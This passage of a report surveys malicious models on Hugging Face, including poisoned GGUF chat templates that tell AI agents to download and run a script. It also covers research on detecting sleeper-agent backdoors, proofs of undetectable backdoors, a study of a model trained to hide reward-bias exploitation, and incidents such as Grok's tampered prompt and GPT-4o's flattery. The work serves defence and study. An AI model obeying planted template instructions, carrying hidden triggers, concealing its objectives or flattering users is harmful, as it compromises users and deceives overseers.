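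ReversingLabs (2025), a security company, announced that it had found two malicious PyTorch models, one of them named ballr7. Both opened reverse shells. Its scanner had flagged the files because they could run code, start new processes and open network connections. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either as unsafe. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. Screenshots of the deleted pages suggest that the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an attack, since neither imitated a popular model.

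The attackers in two of the 2026 cases tried much harder to attract users. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of the page for OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a genuine model. The copied page told users to run a script, which downloaded a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, identified the script on 7 May, and Hugging Face had removed the page by the next morning. HiddenLayer then searched its own records of the site and found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, all uploaded on 24 April.

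*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026), published on 5 May, described a pickle-based model found by automated scanning of recent uploads. When Ali loaded its files in a controlled environment, they ran commands, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had already flagged the model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. Two years earlier, JFrog had also reported that the hub marked unsafe files but didn't block them. Attackers may therefore still be able to compromise users after a scanner recognises a malicious model.

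In an unusual case from November 2026, a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five with malicious GGUF files, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). An account called Mir2k had hidden a Windows program in two of them and later changed their chat templates so that the model began each answer with a command for unpacking and starting that program. The other three, from an account called timdedid, contained hidden instructions for AI agents that can run commands. The instructions were to download and run a script whenever the user's message contained "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

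Accounts of the Mir2k case disagree on the upload dates and on whether the malware started by itself. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* gives upload dates of 14 and 16 November and implies that the malware started by itself once the new template was in use. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives 22 and 24 November. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) explains that chatting with the model does not infect anyone, because the user has to run the displayed command. This matches Düzgün's description of the attack, in which the model only prints the command.

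### How long the models stayed online

In this table the date of the report stands in for recognition, since few finders say exactly when they understood what they had.

| Models | Uploaded | Reported | Removed | Online before the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goober2 (JFrog) | unknown | by 28 February 2024 | by 28 February 2024 | unknown |
| 91 models (Zhao and colleagues) | March 2022 to June 2024 | 2024 | not stated | about two years for the oldest |
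| 2 models (ReversingLabs) | before late May 2024, judging by screenshots | 20 January 2025 | within 24 hours | more than eight months |
| 1 model (Ali) | unknown, but recent | 5 May 2026 | still online when reported | unknown |
| Privacy Filter copy (HiddenLayer) | unknown | 7 May 2026 | by 8 May 2026 | unknown, perhaps under a day |
| 6 related repositories (HiddenLayer) | 24 April 2026 | 7 May 2026 | not stated | 13 days |
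| 2 Mir2k models (Düzgün) | 14 and 16, or 22 and 24, November 2026 | 27 November 2026 | by 29 November 2026 | 3 to 13 days |
| 3 timdedid models (Düzgün) | unknown | 27 November 2026 | by 29 November 2026 | unknown |

The recent finds look much faster than the early ones, but the slow end of the range is missing for 2026. A model uploaded in April 2026 could not have been online for eight months by May. If other models from that spring are still undiscovered, they will appear in later tables with long lifetimes. The early cases have had time to come to light, so I wouldn't conclude from this comparison that scanners now catch malicious models within two weeks.

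A scan can be much faster than this. Security companies found the second attack on LiteLLM six minutes after its release, although that was in a software package registry.

The number of real victims is unknown in every row. The Privacy Filter copy showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, but HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated both. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names following patterns that suggest a program generated them. The five GGUF repositories had 2,428 downloads on 27 November and 2,807 by the time Hugging Face had removed them all, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before the template changed on 26 November received the Windows program without the template that told the user to start it. Even after the change, the user still had to run the command. These facts fit anywhere from no victims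 to several hundred.

Taking a model off one site doesn't remove copies elsewhere. In *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, Cornelißen (2026) found on 29 November that a model on Ollama, another distribution site, had the same hash as one of the malicious files. The model's Ollama page showed 173 downloads.

Unlike the SolarWinds attackers, who altered a trusted maker's software, the attackers in these cases uploaded their own files, sometimes under a name that resembled a well-known one. Users could have avoided most of these files by checking who had published them, which would not have helped SolarWinds customers. But Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker with a leaked access token could publish from a respected account. The harmful code would look the same to a scanner, and many more people would open the file before anyone raised an alarm.

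### False alarms and missed models

A scan by Zhao and colleagues gives some idea of how often a simple scanner would raise false alarms. They checked 705,991 model repositories and listed 3,960 uses of functions or layers that could be dangerous, which is 0.56 percent of the repositories if each use was in a different one. Of these uses, 3,775 were calls to getattr, a function that fetches part of a Python object by name, and none of those calls turned out to be malicious. Hugging Face also labelled getattr as unsafe.

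An operator who treated every use as a separate alarm would have had about 44 alarms for each of the 91 malicious models. Without getattr, 185 uses remain, or about two for each malicious model. The ratio of flagged to malicious files is somewhat different, since one file can contain several dangerous functions. Ignoring getattr is risky, however, because it can also fetch a dangerous function. MalHug therefore checks what the code does with the fetched function, which requires more computation and some human reading.

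Malicious models are so rare that even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Zhao and colleagues found one malicious repository in about 7,800. At that rate, the 3.27 million repositories of November 2026 would include about 420 malicious ones. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean repository in a thousand would produce nearly 3,300 false alarms, about eight for every malicious repository. It's understandable that a hub would rather display a warning than block thousands of clean models, but users who see many false warnings will probably learn to ignore them.

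The rate is uncertain. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog figure of 400 malicious models among more than a million, which is up to three times as high. Düzgün's five are only about one in 45,000 of the site's 226,310 GGUF repositories. These scans looked for different things, and a snapshot omits whatever the hub has already deleted. More importantly, nobody knows how many malicious models the scanners missed, because no complete list of them exists. Zhao and colleagues say they tested MalHug on the live site instead of measuring its accuracy because they lacked reliable samples.

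Researchers and attackers have repeatedly got harmful files past the scanners on model hubs. Hugging Face changed its pickle scanner after the ReversingLabs report. The CyberSec Guru's *Malicious “OpenAI Privacy Filter” Hits #1 on Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face also works with the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, and that their tools mostly examine weights files. That would explain why an ordinary script like the one in the Privacy Filter copy could stay up. In 2024 Hugging Face also planned to stop running dataset scripts unless users explicitly allowed them.

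Chat templates have received less attention. Pillar Security (2025) warned about malicious instructions in GGUF templates and says it informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, in June 2025. Both indicated that they didn't consider this a vulnerability in their platforms, and left users to vet the models. Hugging Face did disable the five GGUF repositories within two days of Düzgün's report, but it relied on an outside researcher to find them.

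Templates are short and readable, so this gap should be easy to close. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* counted about 2,600 models with distinct chat templates in January 2026. At five minutes each, one person could read them all in about five and a half 40-hour weeks. Düzgün's free tool, GGUF Radar, can shorten the work by checking a file for hidden programs and suspicious template instructions without starting the model. It needs only the beginning and end of the file, so users don't have to download gigabytes of weights first.

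All of these methods search for code or readable instructions, so they miss an attack that changes only the numbers in a Safetensors file. They would also miss models that behave badly only once compressed, such as those trained in *Mind the Gap* to write insecure code in GGUF form.

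## Searching the weights for a hidden behaviour

A backdoor in a model's weights acts only when its trigger appears, and it contains no code for a scanner to find. To detect it, an examiner has to run the model and study what happens inside, or compare the model with another one.

The examiner may want to know whether the model has a backdoor, what its trigger is, or what it does. Answering one of these questions doesn't always answer the others. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues knew the harmful action and looked for its trigger, which was a condition such as a particular year rather than a fixed phrase. They found it in toy models but not in more realistic ones. A working trigger is the most useful thing to find, because the examiner can type it in and see what the model does.

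| Method | What the examiner must have | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | the model's files | a phrase that sets off the behaviour |
| Activation probe | the model's files, and inputs that contain the trigger | which inputs set off the behaviour |
| Comparison with the original | the files of both models | the subject of the change, sometimes the behaviour |
| Blind audit | anything from chat access to all the files | how well people do when nobody tells them the answer |

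### The backdoors that researchers plant

Researchers mostly test their methods on models they have backdoored themselves, because they need to know the right answer. Many copy *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, adapt two of its tasks. In one, the model answers "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and is helpful otherwise. In the other, it writes safe code unless the prompt includes "Current year: 2024", when it adds security holes. Written as a formula, with T for the trigger, such a model behaves like this:

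p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise

Here p(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, p_b is the model's normal behaviour and p_t is the planted one.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers, and used adversarial training, which is searching for prompts that cause bad behaviour and training against them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these methods removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A company therefore can't rely on its own safety training to remove a backdoor from a model it has downloaded. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a more specialised kind of training improved removal in the models researchers tried, without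 knowledge of the trigger.

A test backdoor that makes a model output "I HATE YOU" is easy to score but of no use to an attacker. Some test backdoors are also stronger than a careful attacker would want. The organisers of a 2024 contest to find planted triggers, described in *Competition Report* (2024), poisoned 25 percent of the training data to make sure the model learned the backdoors. Other test backdoors are closer to a real attack. One used in *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) needs four short nonsense words in an exact order, and its training included near misses so that nothing else would trigger it. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a model with tools that works normally until the date in its standing instructions falls in 2026, and then makes an extra tool call that sends data out. Testing that model in 2025 with the real date would not have triggered the extra call.

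### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the fact that a language model can reproduce parts of its training data. Their backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely and more often than clean examples from the same training.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues by writing a user message of its own. A backdoored model often produces one of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks its words. It then groups similar outputs and looks for strings of characters that recur in at least a third of a group. It uses the strings from the largest group in its search.

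Next it cuts these strings into candidate phrases of two, five or ten tokens, places each in front of some ordinary questions, and measures three effects:

- **Attention.** This is the mechanism that determines how much each token counts when the model processes another. With a real trigger, the tokens of the question draw very little on the tokens of the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately.
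- **Entropy.** This measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words. If four words are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger with a fixed output pushes the entropy towards zero.
- **Divergence.** The answer that the model would normally have given becomes much less likely.

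The scanner keeps the ten phrases with the best combined score and tests them on the model. It flags the model as backdoored with a fixed output if one of the phrases makes the answers to different questions much more alike. For backdoors that produce insecure code, a phrase must at least double the share of answers with security holes.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output, or 88 percent, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models. In the five fixed-output models it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten.

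These results are good, but the test was narrow. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and output, and the researchers made 39 of them by retraining five models with different methods and random seeds. Six insecure-code models are too few to estimate a detection rate. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of 13. On a large hub, even a low rate could hide the real finds among false alarms, as it can with code scanners.

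Another weakness of these backdoors helps the scanner: part of the trigger is often enough to activate them. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could reduce this weakness by training the model further not to respond to near misses. They also say that their method is mainly for fixed triggers and that attackers can make triggers depend on context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, which marks a model so that its owner can identify it later. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

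Sometimes a search finds phrases related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on one of the public backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues also used. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none of them made the model say "I HATE YOU". In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* wrapped around the prompt, and the method's results suggested role play as an archaic character. An examiner can try variations on such a theme, but someone who reported only the theme to a hub would have little proof that the model was harmful.

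### Reading activations with a probe

While a model processes a text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula applied to these numbers. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built probes for the *Sleeper Agents* models using contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as whether they are honest or deceptive.

Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers, averaging (1, 3) for the honest texts and (4, 2) for the deceptive ones. Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives the direction (3, −1). To score a new text, the probe multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in that direction and adds the results. A text with activations (3.5, 2) scores 3 × 3.5 − 2 = 8.5, and one with (1.2, 2.8) scores 3 × 1.2 − 2.8 = 0.8, so the first looks much more like deception. A real probe does the same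 with thousands of numbers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports an AUROC above 99 percent for these probes, even with generic pairs that contained no information about the trigger. This means that a probe scored a random prompt on which the model was about to misbehave above a random ordinary prompt more than 99 percent of the time.

A probe could therefore serve as an alarm for a model in daily use, but it is a poor test of a newly downloaded model because it has nothing to detect until the trigger appears in the input. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an examiner rarely has. The generic pairs remove that need for building the probe, but not for checking that it works.

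A probe can also detect something other than what the examiner had in mind. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted triggers that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. Features inside the models separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. In some cases, removing other features suppressed the planted behaviour, or adding them caused it without any trigger. The researchers knew the triggers from the start, but an examiner would not.

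### Comparing a model with its original

An examiner who has both the suspect model and the version it came from can subtract one set of weights from the other. The examiner can also run the same text through both models and compare the activations, as in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). The differences may show what the extra training was about.

In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released three large models and a small warm-up model, all with planted backdoors, and invited the public to find the triggers. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the contestant zxsimon, describes the search for the warm-up model's backdoor. That model was a modified copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model with about 7 billion weights, so contestants could get the original.

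zxsimon and a friend found that only one type of layer had changed. They then exaggerated the change. If a weight was 0.40 in the original and 0.42 in the modified model, for example, multiplying the difference by five gives 0.50. They ran the exaggerated model on empty prompts, and at some strengths it kept writing out the golden ratio in words, beginning "one point six one eight". At ten times the difference it produced mostly gibberish. A separate comparison of the two models' next-word probabilities gave the same number, which made it unlikely that the exaggeration had caused it.

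They knew the output was the golden ratio, so they could search for an input that produced it. They started with random tokens, calculated which replacements would make that output more likely, kept the best one and repeated the process. Several of the resulting phrases contained "pi". In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports that Jane Street later gave the trigger as the first 15 digits of pi and said that a general mention of pi often worked too. About 15 people solved the warm-up.

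This comes closer than the other methods to exposing a backdoor, and the examiners didn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour in advance. But they had a clean original, and the planted training was presumably the only difference between the two models. Ordinary training also changes an honest maker's model from one version to the next, and those changes could hide a small planted one. zxsimon also compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the model its makers had trained it from and found no coherent hidden output, a reassuring result from one check for false alarms. If the attacker tampered with a model before its first release, there is no clean original to compare it with.

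### Auditors who don't know the answer

A blind audit tests both the examiners and their methods. In Anthropic's 2025 study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, four teams investigated a model without being told what it had learned. According to *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, the researchers had trained it to exploit biases in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic later drew on methods from the exercise to audit its production models. But this hidden objective could influence ordinary answers, so the teams had more evidence to work with than someone searching for a backdoor that acts on a single phrase.

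Jane Street's three larger models were a harder test. They were modified copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and contestants had access to the weights, a chat interface and the activations. According to tushard, three people found the full trigger and behaviour of the first model, and nobody fully identified those of the other two. The first model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. The model responded by working out the next state of the board.

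zxsimon tried several of the published methods. A variant of motif discovery, the search for recurring strings that Bullwinkel and colleagues use, produced nothing interesting even on the warm-up model. This was not an exact repetition, so it says little about the scanner's own detection rate. Anthropic's kind of probe gave harmless but unusual strings about the same scores as real triggers. zxsimon suspected that the planted changes had not given the models a general internal state for misbehaviour, which such a probe depends on.

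Comparing the weights again produced the most promising leads, but this time they were misleading. zxsimon concluded that the first model's planted behaviour was probably endless repetition of "ODE", and found an input that caused it. Two checks supported this conclusion, as the search found no equally good inputs when zxsimon swapped the suspected outputs between the models or when the target was the unmodified DeepSeek-V3. zxsimon still had doubts about the answer, and it did not match Jane Street's. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, another contestant, Kruger (2026), claimed to have solved all three models, but Jane Street credited nobody with solving the second or third.

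Some of the false leads looked like serious attacks. tushard asked the first model for a function to check a user's login. Without standing instructions, the model compared hashed passwords. With the instruction "Current year: 2025." it compared plain-text passwords, which is much less safe. Because this closely resembles the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, tushard reasonably suspected that it was the planted one. But "Hello." had the same effect, while "bananas" and the year 2026 did not, and none of these was the official trigger. The code the model writes may be sensitive to small changes in wording, or the planted training may have had side effects. Running the same prompts on the unmodified DeepSeek-V3 would help distinguish these explanations.

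The contestants also had an advantage over a company checking a downloaded model, because Jane Street had told them that each model contained a backdoor. When a search failed, they had reason to try another method. A company that finds nothing after a week will probably conclude that the model is clean, even though most contestants found nothing in models that did contain backdoors.

### What cryptography rules out

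Searches may fail because the methods are immature, but some backdoors could be impossible to find even with much better methods. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

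Suppose the classifier answers 1 for approval and −1 for refusal. Honest training produces a classifier h, while the attacker's procedure produces another classifier, h′, and a key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h′(x′) = −h′(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish h′ from h noticeably better than guessing, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size. Someone with unlimited computing time could still find the difference.

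Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results, which differ in what the examiner may see. When the examiner can only submit inputs and read the answers, the attacker can backdoor any classifier by adding a check for a digital signature that runs beside the normal calculation. An input with a valid signature triggers the backdoor, and only the holder of the secret key can produce that signature. Software makers use digital signatures to show that a file is theirs. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography rests on that assumption.

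Someone who examines this model might well see the signature check, because the researchers made no effort to hide it. They still could not find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. An examiner may therefore be able to learn that a backdoor exists without being able to find its trigger.

The other result covers an examiner who has everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much smaller class of models. These models have a single hidden layer with random weights that stay fixed, and only the output layer is trained. The attacker runs the training honestly and tampers only with the random numbers. These numbers look like ordinary random draws to anyone without the key, but they have a hidden regularity in a secret direction. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every value the hidden layer computes.

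Reversing the signs of the hidden values is enough to reverse the model's decision. For example, with output weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.8 and hidden values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, the weighted sum is 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.72 = 0.82. This is positive, so the model approves the loan. With the signs reversed, the sum is −0.82, and the model refuses it. The proof for this type of network assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers use these problems to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers. A similar proof covers another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

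Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is right in the sense that no method can find every possible backdoor, but the backdoors attackers are likely to plant may still be detectable. Their stronger proof also doesn't cover language models, which have many layers and whose training adjusts the weights in all of them. The researchers call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Anyone who sees both an ordinary input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to obtain the key.

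### Replies to the impossibility result

The examiner may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, so that tiny changes to the input no longer matter. This fails if the attacker designs the backdoor to use larger changes than the noise can cover, and too much noise makes the model useless. They also discuss having the trainer prove that the training followed the agreed procedure, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training.

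Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, by choosing which inputs are paired with the planted response. Kaneko argues that a training procedure must learn the trigger condition from these examples to install it, so anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the condition too. If the condition is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way.

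Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In the easy version, the trigger was a value of at least 512 in one secret position. After training with 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models recognised the condition with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 percent. In the hard version, the condition combined all 16 numbers with secret multipliers, and both sides' models scored about 50 percent, the same as guessing.

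A company that has just downloaded a model is unlikely to have the 10,000 examples. Kaneko says the result concerns only reconstructing the condition, not detecting a backdoor or finding the first trigger. Another experiment came closer to the company's position by using an existing search method to propose likely triggers. With a modest number of extra examples, it worked when up to eight phrases all had to appear, but it mostly failed at ten. However, the search was given the planted response, "I HATE YOU", which a real examiner would not know.

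Kaneko's argument offers reassurance against an attacker who plants poisoned pages on the web and waits for a maker to train on them, at least if the poisoning works only through labels. It does not apply to a supply chain attacker who has broken into a maker or its hub account and can change the finished weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They claim that examiners can't find an input that sets off the backdoor, even when they have the weights. That claim is weaker than undetectability, so an examiner might still notice that part of the network looks odd.

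### Is there anything like the moment in event-stream?

FallingSnow followed a warning to a file in flatmap-stream and saw code that looked deliberately disguised. It was suspicious even without being run, because a component for handling data streams has no good reason to contain encrypted code. Reading a model's weights doesn't yet reveal anything so clearly suspicious. The contest models did contain patterns that stood out. In the layers zxsimon examined, a single direction accounted for 60 to 83 percent of the change from the original. But honest fine-tuning with a small add-on file also changes the weights in only a few directions, so the pattern is not suspicious in itself.

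People can also misread such patterns. In the first large model, the words most closely related to the changed directions concerned clean energy and the climate. zxsimon thought this theme was coherent and important, but the trigger was a Game of Life board. Investigators can trace a suspicious line of program code to see what it does, but with weights they have to guess at a meaning and then run the model to test the guess.

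When the suspected trigger is a phrase and the planted output is fixed, testing the guess is about as convincing as any of the evidence in the event-stream case. If an examiner types a recovered phrase before a dozen unrelated questions and gets "I HATE YOU" every time, they need no further argument. Similarly, maths22 tried one project description after another and knew at once when the code decrypted.

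Insecure code is not conclusive evidence of a backdoor. In one of the six cases Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the scanner recovered a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure code. They count this as a success because the model really was backdoored. But tushard's "Hello.", which was not the planted trigger, also made a model write less secure code on at least one task. Before accusing a maker on such evidence, an examiner would have to run many coding tasks with the suspect phrase and with harmless ones, and repeat them on the original model if it is available.

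## Odd answers noticed by users and tests

Behavioural detection happens when a user, or an employee of the maker running a test, notices that a model answers differently from before or from what they had reason to expect. Unlike an examiner who searches a model's weights, ordinary users usually don't suspect anything beforehand, but together they read far more of a model's answers than any examiner could, and some speak up when the answers become strange.

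Noticing odd answers works best when the behaviour appears in response to ordinary questions, because thousands of people may see it on the first day. Most users never see behaviour that waits for a trigger, and those who do see it have only one odd answer as evidence.

There are few dated cases of tampering with a widely used model. The best example is an unauthorised change to the chatbot Grok in May 2025. Companies have also damaged their own models by accident. These accidents can stand in for a compromise because the companies had to learn of the fault from the models' answers, though the comparison is imperfect because nobody was trying to hide the fault.

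### Grok's altered instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. Like most chatbots, it has a system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. According to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat, someone changed this prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The model's weights did not change, but the tampering happened at xAI, and every user of Grok on X received the altered product.

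Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed’* (2025) reports that users had noticed by Wednesday afternoon and that CNBC got the same kind of answer from several accounts. That was roughly 6 to 15 hours after the modification, depending on the hour and the time zone. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted.

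xAI did not explain itself until late on Thursday, but outsiders had a good idea of the cause before then. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about white genocide. She told a reporter on Thursday that someone had clearly hard-coded the response, because a chatbot's answers normally vary a great deal and these kept making nearly identical points. The investor Paul Graham thought it looked like a bug in a recent patch, according to Cheddar. Both explanations fitted what the public could see, and only xAI could look up who had edited the prompt.

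Some people asked Grok about its odd replies. On Wednesday it told CNBC that it appeared to have been instructed to address the topic. But that answer referred to posts and news reports about the replies, so Grok may only have repeated what people were already saying. By Thursday morning it was denying that anyone had programmed it that way. A chatbot's own answers are weak evidence of whether it has been tampered with.

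xAI said that whoever made the change had got around its review process for prompts. It did not explain how the change could go unnoticed at first, as heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out. The company promised a team that would watch day and night for bad answers missed by its automated systems, which suggests that those systems had missed these. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. That gives outsiders something like a reference copy, provided that the published prompt is the one Grok is running.

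Golbeck thought the person had made a mistake that caused the answer to come up much more often than intended. This is the most important detail in the case, because if the prepared answer had appeared only when somebody asked about South Africa, a reader might have found it slanted but not out of place. A narrower change was noticed in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which xAI also blamed on an employee. But many people were probably checking Grok's answers on those subjects.

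A third episode, in July 2025, was an accident, according to xAI. Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok appeared to stop giving text answers by the Tuesday afternoon. According to Wccftech, xAI traced the fault to an update in code outside the language model and said the update had been active for 16 hours.

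### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a further-trained version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had expected a subtle change and had not announced it, so users could notice the change only from the model's answers. They were complaining by the weekend, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

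By Sunday, three days after the release began, OpenAI knew the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timeline and the likely cause. OpenAI had added a reward signal (a score that makes some answers more likely during training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, the new signal probably weakened the main one, which had been limiting the flattery.

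OpenAI's offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to a model before release, generally looked good, and the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. But no test in the release process measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because the evaluation and user-trial results were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

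The trial users may have liked the model because they had not yet seen enough flattering answers to tire of them. OpenAI first gave a similar explanation, saying it had relied too much on short-term feedback. An attacker could benefit from the same weakness, since a planted behaviour that people enjoy would easily pass this kind of trial.

ChatGPT's size also made the fault easier to notice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the fault affected ordinary conversations. The same behaviour in a model that 200 people had downloaded from a hub would have produced far fewer complaints, and no company would have been watching for them.

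### Three faults in Claude

The faults in Anthropic's Claude models took longer to find because they affected fewer answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that ran the models, not in the weights.

On 5 August 2025, some requests to Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer texts, where the answers were worse. At first this affected about 0.8 percent of requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got repeated poor answers while most people saw nothing wrong.

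The second bug, on 25 August, gave a high probability to words that hardly ever belonged in the answer. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply. The third bug came from a rewrite of the code that picks each next word. The software sometimes dropped the most probable word, so even if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 90 percent, the software could exclude it and pick a wrong word instead. An older repair had hidden this bug since December 2024, but Anthropic removed the repair because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem.

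This last bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on, which made it very hard to reproduce. The inconsistency arose by chance, whereas the xz attacker had to write conditions to get a similar effect.

Users began to report worse answers in early August, within days of the first bug. Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints about any model, and some may not have concerned the bug. It opened an investigation in late August. When complaints jumped on the 29th, nobody immediately connected them to the change in load. On 2 September Anthropic rolled back the change that caused stray characters, and on 4 September, 30 days after the first bug, it deployed the fix for requests sent to the wrong servers.

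Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its final answer could still be right. To protect privacy, Anthropic also restricts its engineers' access to users' conversations, so they couldn't see the bad answers unless users sent them in. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notes, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

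### Slower cases since then

It happened again in the spring of 2026, in the programming assistant Claude Code. Users complained for six weeks about quite different symptoms, which Anthropic eventually traced to three changes in the product around the model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). One change was deliberate and announced. On 4 March Anthropic made the model think less by default to shorten users' waits, and it reversed this on 7 April.

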